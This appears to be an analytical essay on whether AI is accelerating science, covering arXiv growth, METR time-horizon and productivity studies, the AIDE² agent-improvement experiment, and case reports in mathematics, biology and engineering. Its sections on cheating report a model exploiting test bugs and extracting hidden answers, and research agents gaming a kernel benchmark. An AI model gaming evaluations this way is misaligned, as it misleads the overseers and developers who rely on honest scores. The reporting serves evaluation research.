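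Language models have had a more obvious effect on the number of papers. arXiv is a free online archive where scientists post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives its monthly totals:

| Month | Papers submitted to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |

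Submissions to arXiv took eight years to double, then doubled again in two. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, calling this a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) expected them to.

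It is hard to tell how much extra science these papers contain. telescoper blames AI for most of the growth and thinks it lets authors flood the archive with boilerplate. Avasthi (2026) objects that scientists using AI can now get from a question to a result in days instead of months, and that the cap makes the pace of publication depend on volunteer moderators' time. She also notes that submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, while submissions overall doubled. We would expect this if the AI-research claim were true, but also if people were rushing into a fashionable and well-paid field.

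A scientist can publish twice as many papers without making twice as many discoveries. AI makes it easier to write up a result, split it across several papers, or run a familiar analysis on another dataset. In Jones's model with θ at −1, if writing accounts for a tenth of the cost of research, making it free would speed up discovery by at most 23%, however many more papers came out. Requarth, in *AI won’t fix a broken system*, quotes a comparison of increasing paper output to adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the delay.

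More papers could slow progress if readers can't find the good ones. September's submissions led to almost 9,000 support requests for arXiv's staff and moderators. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that language models speed up the writing of papers but make complex, polished language a less reliable sign of good science. They also found that scientists who use these models discover more diverse earlier work. That could help them make connections between fields, though a longer list of references doesn't prove that they have.

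### Smarter machines in a familiar world

Smith thinks machines smarter than people have already arrived, but "the world remains much the same". Employment has changed little, and US productivity growth has been fairly strong but not remarkable. One explanation he considers comes from the AI researcher François Chollet, who sees intelligence as efficiency in using information. Efficiency has an upper limit, so improving it may be like making an already round ball slightly rounder.

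Smith regards this as possible but unproven, and he thinks AI could transform the economy even if it is true. Companies can add AI workers by building data centres, whereas the number of people depends on birth rates. AI could also learn skills that no single person has. Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. According to Smith, nobody at Zeiss could explain how the company does it, because the method consists of many small tricks spread among its employees. An AI with sensors throughout a factory might work out such tricks and improve on them.

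His most ambitious suggestion is that some parts of nature follow "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for people to understand or explain but that AI could still use. He gives human language as an example, since AI learned to use it after researchers had spent decades looking for simple rules. If turbulence or plasma were similar, AI could open up areas of science that people can't reach.

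The Zeiss example supports Erdil and Barnett because it involves making ordinary production more efficient. Cloud laws would support the frontier claim, although Smith attributes the advantage more to memory and data handling than to superior reasoning. He has shown that such laws are possible in one area, language, but not how common they are.

The lack of visible change is only weak evidence against either view. Today's AI is not yet superintelligent in the sense used here. Businesses also need time to reorganize around new tools, and official statistics may miss some of the change. Epoch AI estimates that US growth figures have been about 0.3 percentage points too low because they leave out most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the country. That error is nearly as large as all the growth that Erdil and Barnett attribute to research.

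Data from before highly capable AI can't show what happens when researchers become far more able. They are also limited as evidence about adding more researchers, because Forethought's ten-million-fold increase in research effort is far outside the historical record. A relationship estimated from growth of 4% a year could break down long before effort increased that much, in either direction.

Bloom and colleagues' method could give an early sign of AI's effect on frontier work. If chip designers, for example, began to maintain the same rate of improvement with less research spending each year, including spending on AI, research productivity would be rising after decades of decline. That would be much better evidence than another doubling in the number of papers.

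## Controlled tests of AI on research tasks

Publication counts can rise without more discoveries being made. In a controlled test, the testers set the task and the scoring in advance and often give skilled people the same task, so a better score usually means better work.

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, asks AI agents to replicate published AI papers. It grades 8,316 parts of the work separately, and the best system at the time scored 21%. An agent could earn that score by doing a fifth of the work on every paper without fully replicating any of them. PaperBench measures research engineering more than frontier research, because each paper's authors had already come up with the idea and shown that it worked.

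Models have improved so quickly since then that testers struggle to make tasks hard enough. METR expanded its main set of software tasks in January 2026, but the expanded set was soon nearly saturated, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

### How METR measures time horizons

A percentage score depends on which tasks the testers happened to include, and it can't rise above 100%. The time horizon avoids both problems to some extent by measuring difficulty in human working time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can. It then averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

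chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time people need, h is the agent's time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

An agent with a long horizon can still be unreliable on long tasks. If b were 1, an agent with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 7 hours, and 90% of the time on 3-hour tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about 16 minutes. In a project where one failed step ruins the rest, the 16-minute figure could matter more than the 27-hour one.

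The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the project, so someone who already knew the code would often be quicker.

METR estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning it would succeed about half the time on tasks that take people that long. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running more copies on the same task would therefore help mainly with the mixed third.

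### Tenfold longer tasks each year

In METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimization tasks.

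One of those optimization tasks is close to real AI research. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to rewrite the training program for a small language model so that the model reaches a set level of performance sooner. METR gives AI agents a version with a limited budget. A faster program is a small gain in software efficiency, which would have to keep doubling in a software intelligence explosion. Largely because of results on this task, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on work with checkable answers. METR still thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI R&D. Anthropic had the chance to edit METR's summary before METR approved it.

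METR considers measurements above 16 hours on the January set of tasks unreliable, which is one reason it needed harder tasks. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the set's 31 tasks that take people 8 hours or more, and used estimates for the others.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This makes sense because if every task took people twice as long as METR thought, every model's horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same.

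An error that grows with the length of the task, however, would distort the estimated growth rate. If METR happened to recruit stronger people for its hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would be growing faster than METR estimates. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data.

The growth rate is the more useful result for assessing the feedback claim. In METR's original data, from 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months. The doubling time has since shortened, as we would expect if AI were already speeding up AI research.

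Time horizons would also double faster if companies had found a better way to train models on tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but these were concentrated in programming and mathematics, which companies have deliberately targeted. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that it ran without external tools, but it had only about a year of older results for that test and could easily have missed a change. The faster doubling therefore seems consistent with Good's loop without being strong evidence for it.

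### When the score comes from cheating

Some gains on these tests come from cheating. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

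METR warned that the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. Missing them makes a cheating model look more capable than it is, while marking every such run as a failure may make it look less capable, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

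In a company that used AI to improve AI, this would be the evaluation problem Genewein and colleagues describe. The developer might build the next model on a change that doesn't work.

### Developers who were slower with AI

A model can do well on isolated tasks and still not help much with real projects. METR tested this in 2025 by asking experienced open-source developers to list tasks they already planned to do on their own projects, then randomly deciding whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers thought it was speeding them up (*METR's developer productivity research*, 2026).

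That mismatch is a good reason to be wary of self-reported gains, including the fourfold figure from Anthropic's engineers that Cunningham and colleagues used to calibrate their model. The engineers had much better AI than the developers in the trial, so they may well be faster, but their own impressions are poor evidence of how much faster.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR (2026) published the results alongside the earlier one:

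| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | Original group | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025 | 10 from the original group | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025 | 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. *METR's developer productivity research* criticizes people for citing the second row as proof of an 18% productivity boost, which METR doesn't claim. METR called its data very weak evidence of how much the speed-up had grown.

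The trial had problems because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were withholding some tasks from the trial because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

If developers keep even a few tasks out of a trial, the results can miss most of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which takes ten hours by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two, so the total falls from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer leaves those two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

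The study had other problems. Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others started an AI agent on one task and worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't easily say how long either had taken. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to put up with slow work.

METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound. I would expect that too, because people held back the tasks where AI would help most, and it is hard to see how leaving those out of the trial could exaggerate AI's benefits.

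### The same task with a weaker and a stronger AI

METR had listed several other designs that might avoid these problems, including giving everyone the same task, which it has now piloted in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly gave each of them one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

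Both groups in the pilot had AI, and participants could not hold back tasks. Because only the quality of the AI differed, the pilot also comes closer than the developer trials to measuring the returns to better AI. Cunningham and colleagues had asked for an experiment of this kind. They estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make research about 15% more productive for the software loop to sustain itself. A 1.8-fold gain would meet that threshold only if Fable 5 scored no more than about four points above Opus 4.6.

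Even then, the gain would apply to one task that suits AI unusually well because a program's speed is easy to measure. Researchers spend much of their day on work with no such measure. METR presents the pilot as an unpolished note, and estimating the effect on research as a whole would take many more tasks.

### An agent that rewrites research agents

The tests so far measure a single step, in which AI does or speeds up a piece of research. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried a small-scale version of the full loop, in which AI research agents improve AI research agents. Their system, AIDE², improves an agent's harness, the code that controls what the language model sees, which attempts to develop further and which one to submit. The language models stayed the same throughout.

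In AIDE²'s inner loop, a research agent works on tasks such as training a machine-learning model or improving another agent's harness. It edits code, sees a score and tries again until it has spent a fixed amount of money. The system then grades the agent's chosen solution on hidden data. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the grades of all the research agents so far and rewrites the code of the best one. If the rewrite earns a higher grade, the next round starts from it.

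Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. Seven of them set a new best grade, raising it from 0.703 to 0.778. The company behind the project, Weco AI, had spent two years developing a research agent by hand, and that agent scored 0.749. One further run accepted two rewrites, and another accepted four.

The seven improvements are weaker evidence than they may seem. Grades vary by luck, so about four of the 99 rewrites would have set a new record even if all had been exactly as good as the original. The timing is more convincing. Lucky records mostly come early, when there are few earlier grades to beat, but the run produced five from the 28th rewrite onwards, compared with about 1.3 expected by chance alone.

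Srikanth and colleagues also tried the agents on four tests that were not used to choose the rewrites, which makes the results better evidence. The tests covered programming contests, machine-learning competitions, research code and weather forecasting, and the final agent matched or beat the hand-built one on all four. The weather result is the most surprising, because the agent had to improve a physics-based forecasting model and nothing in the eight-day run resembled that task. However, that result comes from a single task with three attempts.

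An earlier version, accepted at step 47, did better than the final agent on the machine-learning competitions and the weather task. So the later rewrites raised the agent's overall grade but made it worse at some kinds of research.

Many of the changes made the agent more efficient. The original agent showed the model its whole history at every step, while the final version showed it a short summary, which made the prompts up to about 50 times shorter. Shorter prompts can allow more attempts within a fixed budget. The final agent also switched between five broad strategies instead of always refining its best solution so far. In Tadepalli's terms, the shorter prompts improve efficiency more than capability, and in his model progress accelerates only if both improve.

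### Did the agent learn to exploit the scoring?

A loop that selects for high grades could easily produce agents that are good at getting them and little else. Srikanth and colleagues checked for this with kernels, small programs that run calculations on a chip. Each agent tried to speed up kernels in an isolated test. The researchers then put the kernels into real training programs to see how much of the speedup remained.

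The original agent exploited the isolated test in 55% of 38 cases. The rate was 39% for the version from step 47, 32% for the final agent, and 39% for the hand-built agent. The drop from the original agent to the final one is encouraging, but the final agent exploited the test in only about three fewer cases than the hand-built one.

One rewrite added a standing instruction that hidden data would decide the score and that the model should prefer solutions likely to hold up. That may explain some of the improvement, but the experiment didn't test each change separately. In another rewrite, the outer agent repaired a scoring program that crashed on every case if a single case failed, rather than looking for a way to exploit the fault.

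### Whether the better agent was a better improver

None of this yet shows recursive self-improvement in the sense used here, because the hand-built agent did all the rewriting, and the research agents it improved never took over that work. Progress also showed no sign of speeding up during the eight-day run, with five of the seven improvements coming in the first half.

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) gives a criterion for what is missing. A system achieves "recursive gain" if it helps build a successor that is better at making the next improvement, either because a similar step takes less work or because the same resources and information yield a bigger one. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue across a sequence of systems. An agent could become excellent at forecasting the weather without meeting this criterion if it were no better at improving agents.

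Srikanth and colleagues ran a test that fits the criterion well. They used the agent from step 47 as the outer agent in three runs and the hand-built agent in another three. All six runs started from the same research agent and lasted 50 steps. The average final grades were almost identical, 0.780 for the step-47 agent and 0.782 for the hand-built one. On average, the step-47 agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, and the hand-built one after about 40.

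Three runs each are too few to tell whether the difference in speed is real, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They say a definitive comparison would cost too much. A real difference would count as recursive gain, because the new agent would have made a comparable improvement in half the steps.

Testing a rewrite costs far more than thinking of one, so this loop depends heavily on research compute. A cleverer outer agent could make the loop much cheaper only by needing fewer tests, and the 20-step figure is tentative evidence of that advantage.

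Sunehag also points out that progress can accelerate without any recursive gain. Each improvement might take more work than the last, while the capacity to do that work grows even faster. He cites GitHub's count of 7.38 billion code changes in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. A company's AI could therefore improve faster and faster because the company was running more agents on more chips, even if each new agent was no more efficient than its predecessor at producing the next.

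### Choosing a problem and judging an unclear result

In nearly all these tests, someone else had chosen the problem and supplied a way to measure success. AIDE² could decide how to search for a better weather model, but not whether to work on weather models at all. Researchers at the frontier constantly have to choose which problems to work on, and often can't tell from the first results whether they chose well.

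In one task from METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Such arguments have no answer key, so rating them is a little like interpreting an ambiguous experiment.

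The models are improving at this work too. METR's researchers rated the test designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. There is no obvious way to compare this progress with a doubling of the time horizon every 3.6 months. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

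Progress at choosing research directions may also be slower, because companies can't easily train models to do this the way they train them to code. A program can check code, but it may take years to learn whether a research direction was right.

Ordinary office work raises a similar difficulty. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, where she works. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that score highest on its capabilities index. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that time horizons extrapolated from METR's, at an 80% success rate, are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own employees' work. He concludes that the charts are wrong, but a more charitable explanation is that METR's tasks, as METR itself stresses, are self-contained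 and clearly specified, unlike a company's work.

These results fit the AI-research claim better than the frontier claim. AI already matches skilled people at much of the checkable work in AI research, and it is improving very quickly. It does worse at the judgement that frontier problems seem to need most, although the tests of judgement are few and rough. Testers could give several agents the same budget and let each choose its own problem, but someone would still have to decide which problems were worth solving.

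<!-- Editor's correction: in the last paragraph under "Developers who were slower with AI", the sentence should read: "METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound, and it is hard to see how keeping the best cases for AI out of the trial could exaggerate its benefits." -->

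## Case reports from mathematics, biology, medicine and engineering

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis had been the most famous open problem in mathematics for generations, so nobody had to decide whether it was worth proving. A result like this is more direct evidence of what AI can do at the frontier than any benchmark score. But it has no control group, so interpreting it requires knowing who did which part of the work and how many other attempts failed.

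### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this would give the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can differ from the standard estimate. For example, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate can't be off by more than about 1.1 million.

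Claude had tried the Riemann hypothesis before and failed. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician had asked it to "take a real stab" at the problem. Scientific American reported that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work, while its human supervisors did little more than encourage it. The attempt produced a partial result about what share of the zeros lie on the critical line, which Anthropic called an unintended byproduct. The mathematician James Maynard saw "no pathway" from those approaches to the hypothesis itself.

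In the successful attempt, an expert, Alpöge, chose the approach. He had planned since his student days to work on the problem decades later, and had tried to learn every tool that might help. He started from an argument that Sergei Stepanov had used on an easier version of the problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov limited the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial with a repeated zero at each one. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every solution, there are at most ten solutions. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

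Alpöge found two promising ideas in a simplified setting and steered the work towards the corresponding setting for the real problem. Those ideas led him and Claude to try imitating repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, or a thousand lifts for a million numbers. Alpöge thinks this one suggestion would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". His timeline begins on 6 October, about six weeks before he had the proof.

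He writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits he has little mastery of some of the mathematics in the proof, and that parts of his timeline paraphrase an AI's summary. His note is therefore better evidence of what he contributed than of how Claude found the rest. Other people's AI also helped, as he recognized one of OpenAI's earlier results as Stepanov's argument without the repeated zeros.

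Claude failed without an expert and later succeeded with one, but the second attempt also used different ideas and perhaps a better model. The two attempts therefore don't show whether the expert made the difference. Nobody has made a comparison that would separate these causes, such as pairing the same model with a less expert partner.

### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge published no paper, only code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he thought it would be inappropriate to post it.

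A valid Lean proof can still mislead people if it proves something slightly different from the famous statement. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Experts had already vetted the statement, which comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory.

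One of the independent checkers verified the proof in less than half an hour, which is very fast for such a long argument (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Rubinstein confirmed the result with his own checks (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). He also confirmed a much shorter version that Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted on 25 November. That version has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original's length.

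Human understanding of the proof still lags far behind the computer checking. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it rests on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright and takes some of its inputs from the Lean code. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. AI also helped check human work that week. When Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI, readers using AI models found problems in it within about eight hours.

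The proof's immediate effect is mostly on other theorems. Mathematicians had proved many results by assuming the hypothesis or a more general version, which Alpöge also proved. Those results no longer need the assumption. One is that Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers always gives the right answer. Few programmers will notice, because they already had fast tests they trusted. If the proof's greatest value is in ideas that people can use elsewhere, most of that value is still to come.

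### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Another famous problem, finding faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers), seems closer to AI research because training a language model consists largely of multiplying them. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Large matrices can be treated as two-by-two grids of smaller ones, and repeating his method at each level lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81.

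By 2026, researchers had lowered the upper bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication to about 2.371. The exponent can't be lower than 2, because any method has to produce n² numbers, but nobody had ruled out 2 itself. Maier (2026) writes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that many researchers expected the exponent to be 2.

OpenAI's AI-generated proofs settled the question at 9/4. The first, released on 2 October, established that methods with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4 exist, but it didn't construct one. By the end of the month, Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, had done so. His construction packs the work of c + 2 polynomial multiplications into c of them, at the price of slightly longer polynomials, and then applies this packing many times. It can reach any exponent above

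(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c−1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 this is 2.367, already better than people had managed in more than fifty years. It falls to 2.261 with c = 100 and approaches 9/4 as c grows.

OpenAI's second proof, released on 24 November, shows that no method can do better. If one could, using it repeatedly would shrink networks that test whether all the words on a list are different, until the networks were smaller than another theorem allows. OpenAI also published a Lean proof of the exponent. The Lean proof doesn't cover methods that use division, but Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't change the exponent over infinite number systems.

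The answer is also some evidence that AI trained on human writing can do more than repeat what experts believe, since many experts believed something else.

None of this makes AI training faster. The exponent describes how the number of operations grows as matrices become enormous, and it leaves out the constant multiplier. If the new method takes C × n^2.25 operations for a matrix with n rows, it beats the ordinary method only when n is greater than C^(4/3). If C is 1,000, the matrices need more than 10,000 rows, which computers handle easily. If C is a trillion, they need more than 10^16 rows, and no computer could store them. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic" because the constants are enormous.

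The theorem leaves plenty of room for practical improvements. For matrices with 10,000 rows, OpenAI's lower bound is about 500 million multiplications, while the ordinary method takes a trillion.

### When the AI has the main idea

On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper with a new method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest way to connect a network, such as the least cable needed to link a set of towns. The method uses no random choices and takes time proportional to the number of possible links, which computer scientists had wanted for decades. In a passage Aaronson quotes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

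This is nearly the reverse of Alpöge's account, in which a person supplied the early ideas and the AI carried them much further. Original ideas in mathematics can now come from either a person or an AI. In both cases, though, people had decided long ago that the problem was worth solving. The spanning tree result is also mostly of theoretical value, because Bernard Chazelle's method from 2000 was already slower by only a tiny factor on any network that could exist.

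### An enzyme system without a known function

Biology has no equivalent of Lean. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. That is up to 20,000 hours of searching, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does. Finding out takes laboratory work, and a practical use could take much longer, as it did with CRISPR.

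It is also unclear how much credit the AI deserves. Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. In *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), he told CNN that he wasn't alleging deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says that it didn't train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team can't see them.

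Even if the agents found the system without any help, the Copenhagen team already had much the same result, so the world may only have learned of it sooner than it would have from that team. The search is better evidence that AI can go through a lot of data quickly than that it can find what biologists would have missed.

### One drug, stage by stage

Drug development is slower still. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to target in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design rentosertib, a drug that blocks that protein. People then tested the molecule in cells and animals. Ren and colleagues (2024) report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that it took about 18 months to go from finding the target to naming a candidate drug.

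The typical times below come from Paul and colleagues (2010), *How to Improve R&D Productivity*:

| Stage | Typical time | Rentosertib |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 years | About 1.5 years |
| Safety tests before human trials | 1 year | About 1 year |
| Human trials and approval | 8 years | Small patient trial published after just over 3 years |

Only the first stage became clearly shorter. It took 18 months instead of the typical 4.5 years, and the time saved is probably more than three years because only the 18 months include choosing the protein.

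In the patient trial, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 71 people the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, mainly to test its safety. Their paper, *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, reports that the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while the 17 on placebo lost an average of 20. The groups were small, and combining their published margins of error gives a difference between about −11 and 249 millilitres. The drug may well work, but chance could also explain the result.

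Finding a molecule typically takes a third of the 13.5-year process. Matching rentosertib's pace would make the whole process about 1.3 times as fast, and even designing molecules instantly would make it only 1.5 times as fast. AI could do more by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. Paul and colleagues put the chance of getting through the second phase of human trials at about one in three, so doubling it would roughly double the number of approved drugs from the same candidates. One small trial isn't enough to show that AI has improved those odds.

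### Engineering that feeds back into AI

Some engineering discoveries directly help build the next AI system. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves computer programs by trial and error. Gemini models propose changes, an automatic scorer runs and rates each version, and the best versions become starting points for more changes. People choose the problem and decide how to score the programs.

Google DeepMind said in its May 2025 announcement of AlphaEvolve, which METR quotes, that the system had found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces. This made one important part of Gemini's code run 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The theorem about the exponent, though far deeper than this modest programming improvement, didn't help AI training.

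The two percentages imply that this code had taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even cutting its running time to zero would have saved no more than that. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a 1% gain equals about three days of progress. A company would need a steady stream of such gains to speed up noticeably.

The same announcement describes two other gains. AlphaEvolve found a way of scheduling jobs that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power. It also removed unnecessary parts from an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips, a small example of AI improving the hardware it runs on. The new design had to pass tests to confirm that it still calculated correctly.

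OpenAI reported a larger, more recent gain of more than 15% in the efficiency of text generation. It said the gain resulted from training a "speculator", a component that guesses upcoming words so that the main model can produce text faster, and that GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored that training. Five gains of that size, compounded, would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. It isn't clear from OpenAI's statement whether the model also came up with the idea for the training run.

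### Whether discoveries are coming faster

If AI is making many discoveries that people wouldn't have made as soon, the overall rate of discovery should rise. In August 2026 METR searched all the public data it could find for such a rise since the start of the year. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

Security flaws showed the clearest acceleration. The last column compares the pace in 2026 with the whole of 2025:

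| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Pace in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

Many of these flaws were minor. Of the 15 cURL flaws that METR could link to AI, 12 had the lowest severity rating. Known attacks also grew much more slowly than known flaws. One database of exploited flaws grew 10% in half a year while disclosures grew 45%, although attacks often come months after a flaw becomes public. Epoch AI thinks a further spike in July was almost certainly partly, but not necessarily entirely, due to flaws becoming easier to find. METR suggests that people may also be spending far more on looking for them.

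METR found a smaller and less certain acceleration in mathematics. In 2026, AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists. One was the Jacobian conjecture, for which Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample in three or more dimensions. Solutions to the many problems Paul Erdős posed also seemed to be coming faster, but METR had to use the dates of papers to guess when people had solved many of them.

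The seven measures of algorithmic progress showed no clear acceleration. They include the NanoGPT speedrun, to which AI had made five contributions, and the chess program Stockfish, which was still improving at about its usual rate. METR found this puzzling because researchers had recently beaten records on five optimization problems with a simple model and very little computing power.

These data were the closest to AI research, so they count somewhat against the AI-research claim. But companies have good reason to keep better training methods secret, and Anthropic had limited how much the public version of Fable 5 would help with developing frontier language models. Outsiders trying to speed up training may therefore have had weaker help than Anthropic's staff.

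One of the seven measures was the exponent of matrix multiplication. METR pointed out in August that it had fallen by only 0.0024 since 2010 and that people had proved every improvement. Two months later, AI lowered it by 0.12, about 50 times as much. When a field advances in rare jumps, years of little progress are very weak evidence about what will happen next.

The sharpest rise was in work where AI can search through a lot of code and test what it finds. The search for bugs sped up more than progress on famous open problems, which suggests that novelty wasn't what mattered most. We can't tell how much more from the counts, because a theorem and a minor flaw each count as one discovery. But the pattern fits METR (2026)'s observation that AI agents do best where progress is easy to verify.

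### The failures that go unpublished

Scientists and companies mostly announce what worked. If one AI system solves 10 of 20 problems and another solves 10 of 10,000, outsiders may see ten impressive papers in both cases. Torres reports that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt. That total doesn't show how many prompts failed. Some published results also turn out to be wrong: OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts that month, none of which had a Lean proof, because of a sign error.

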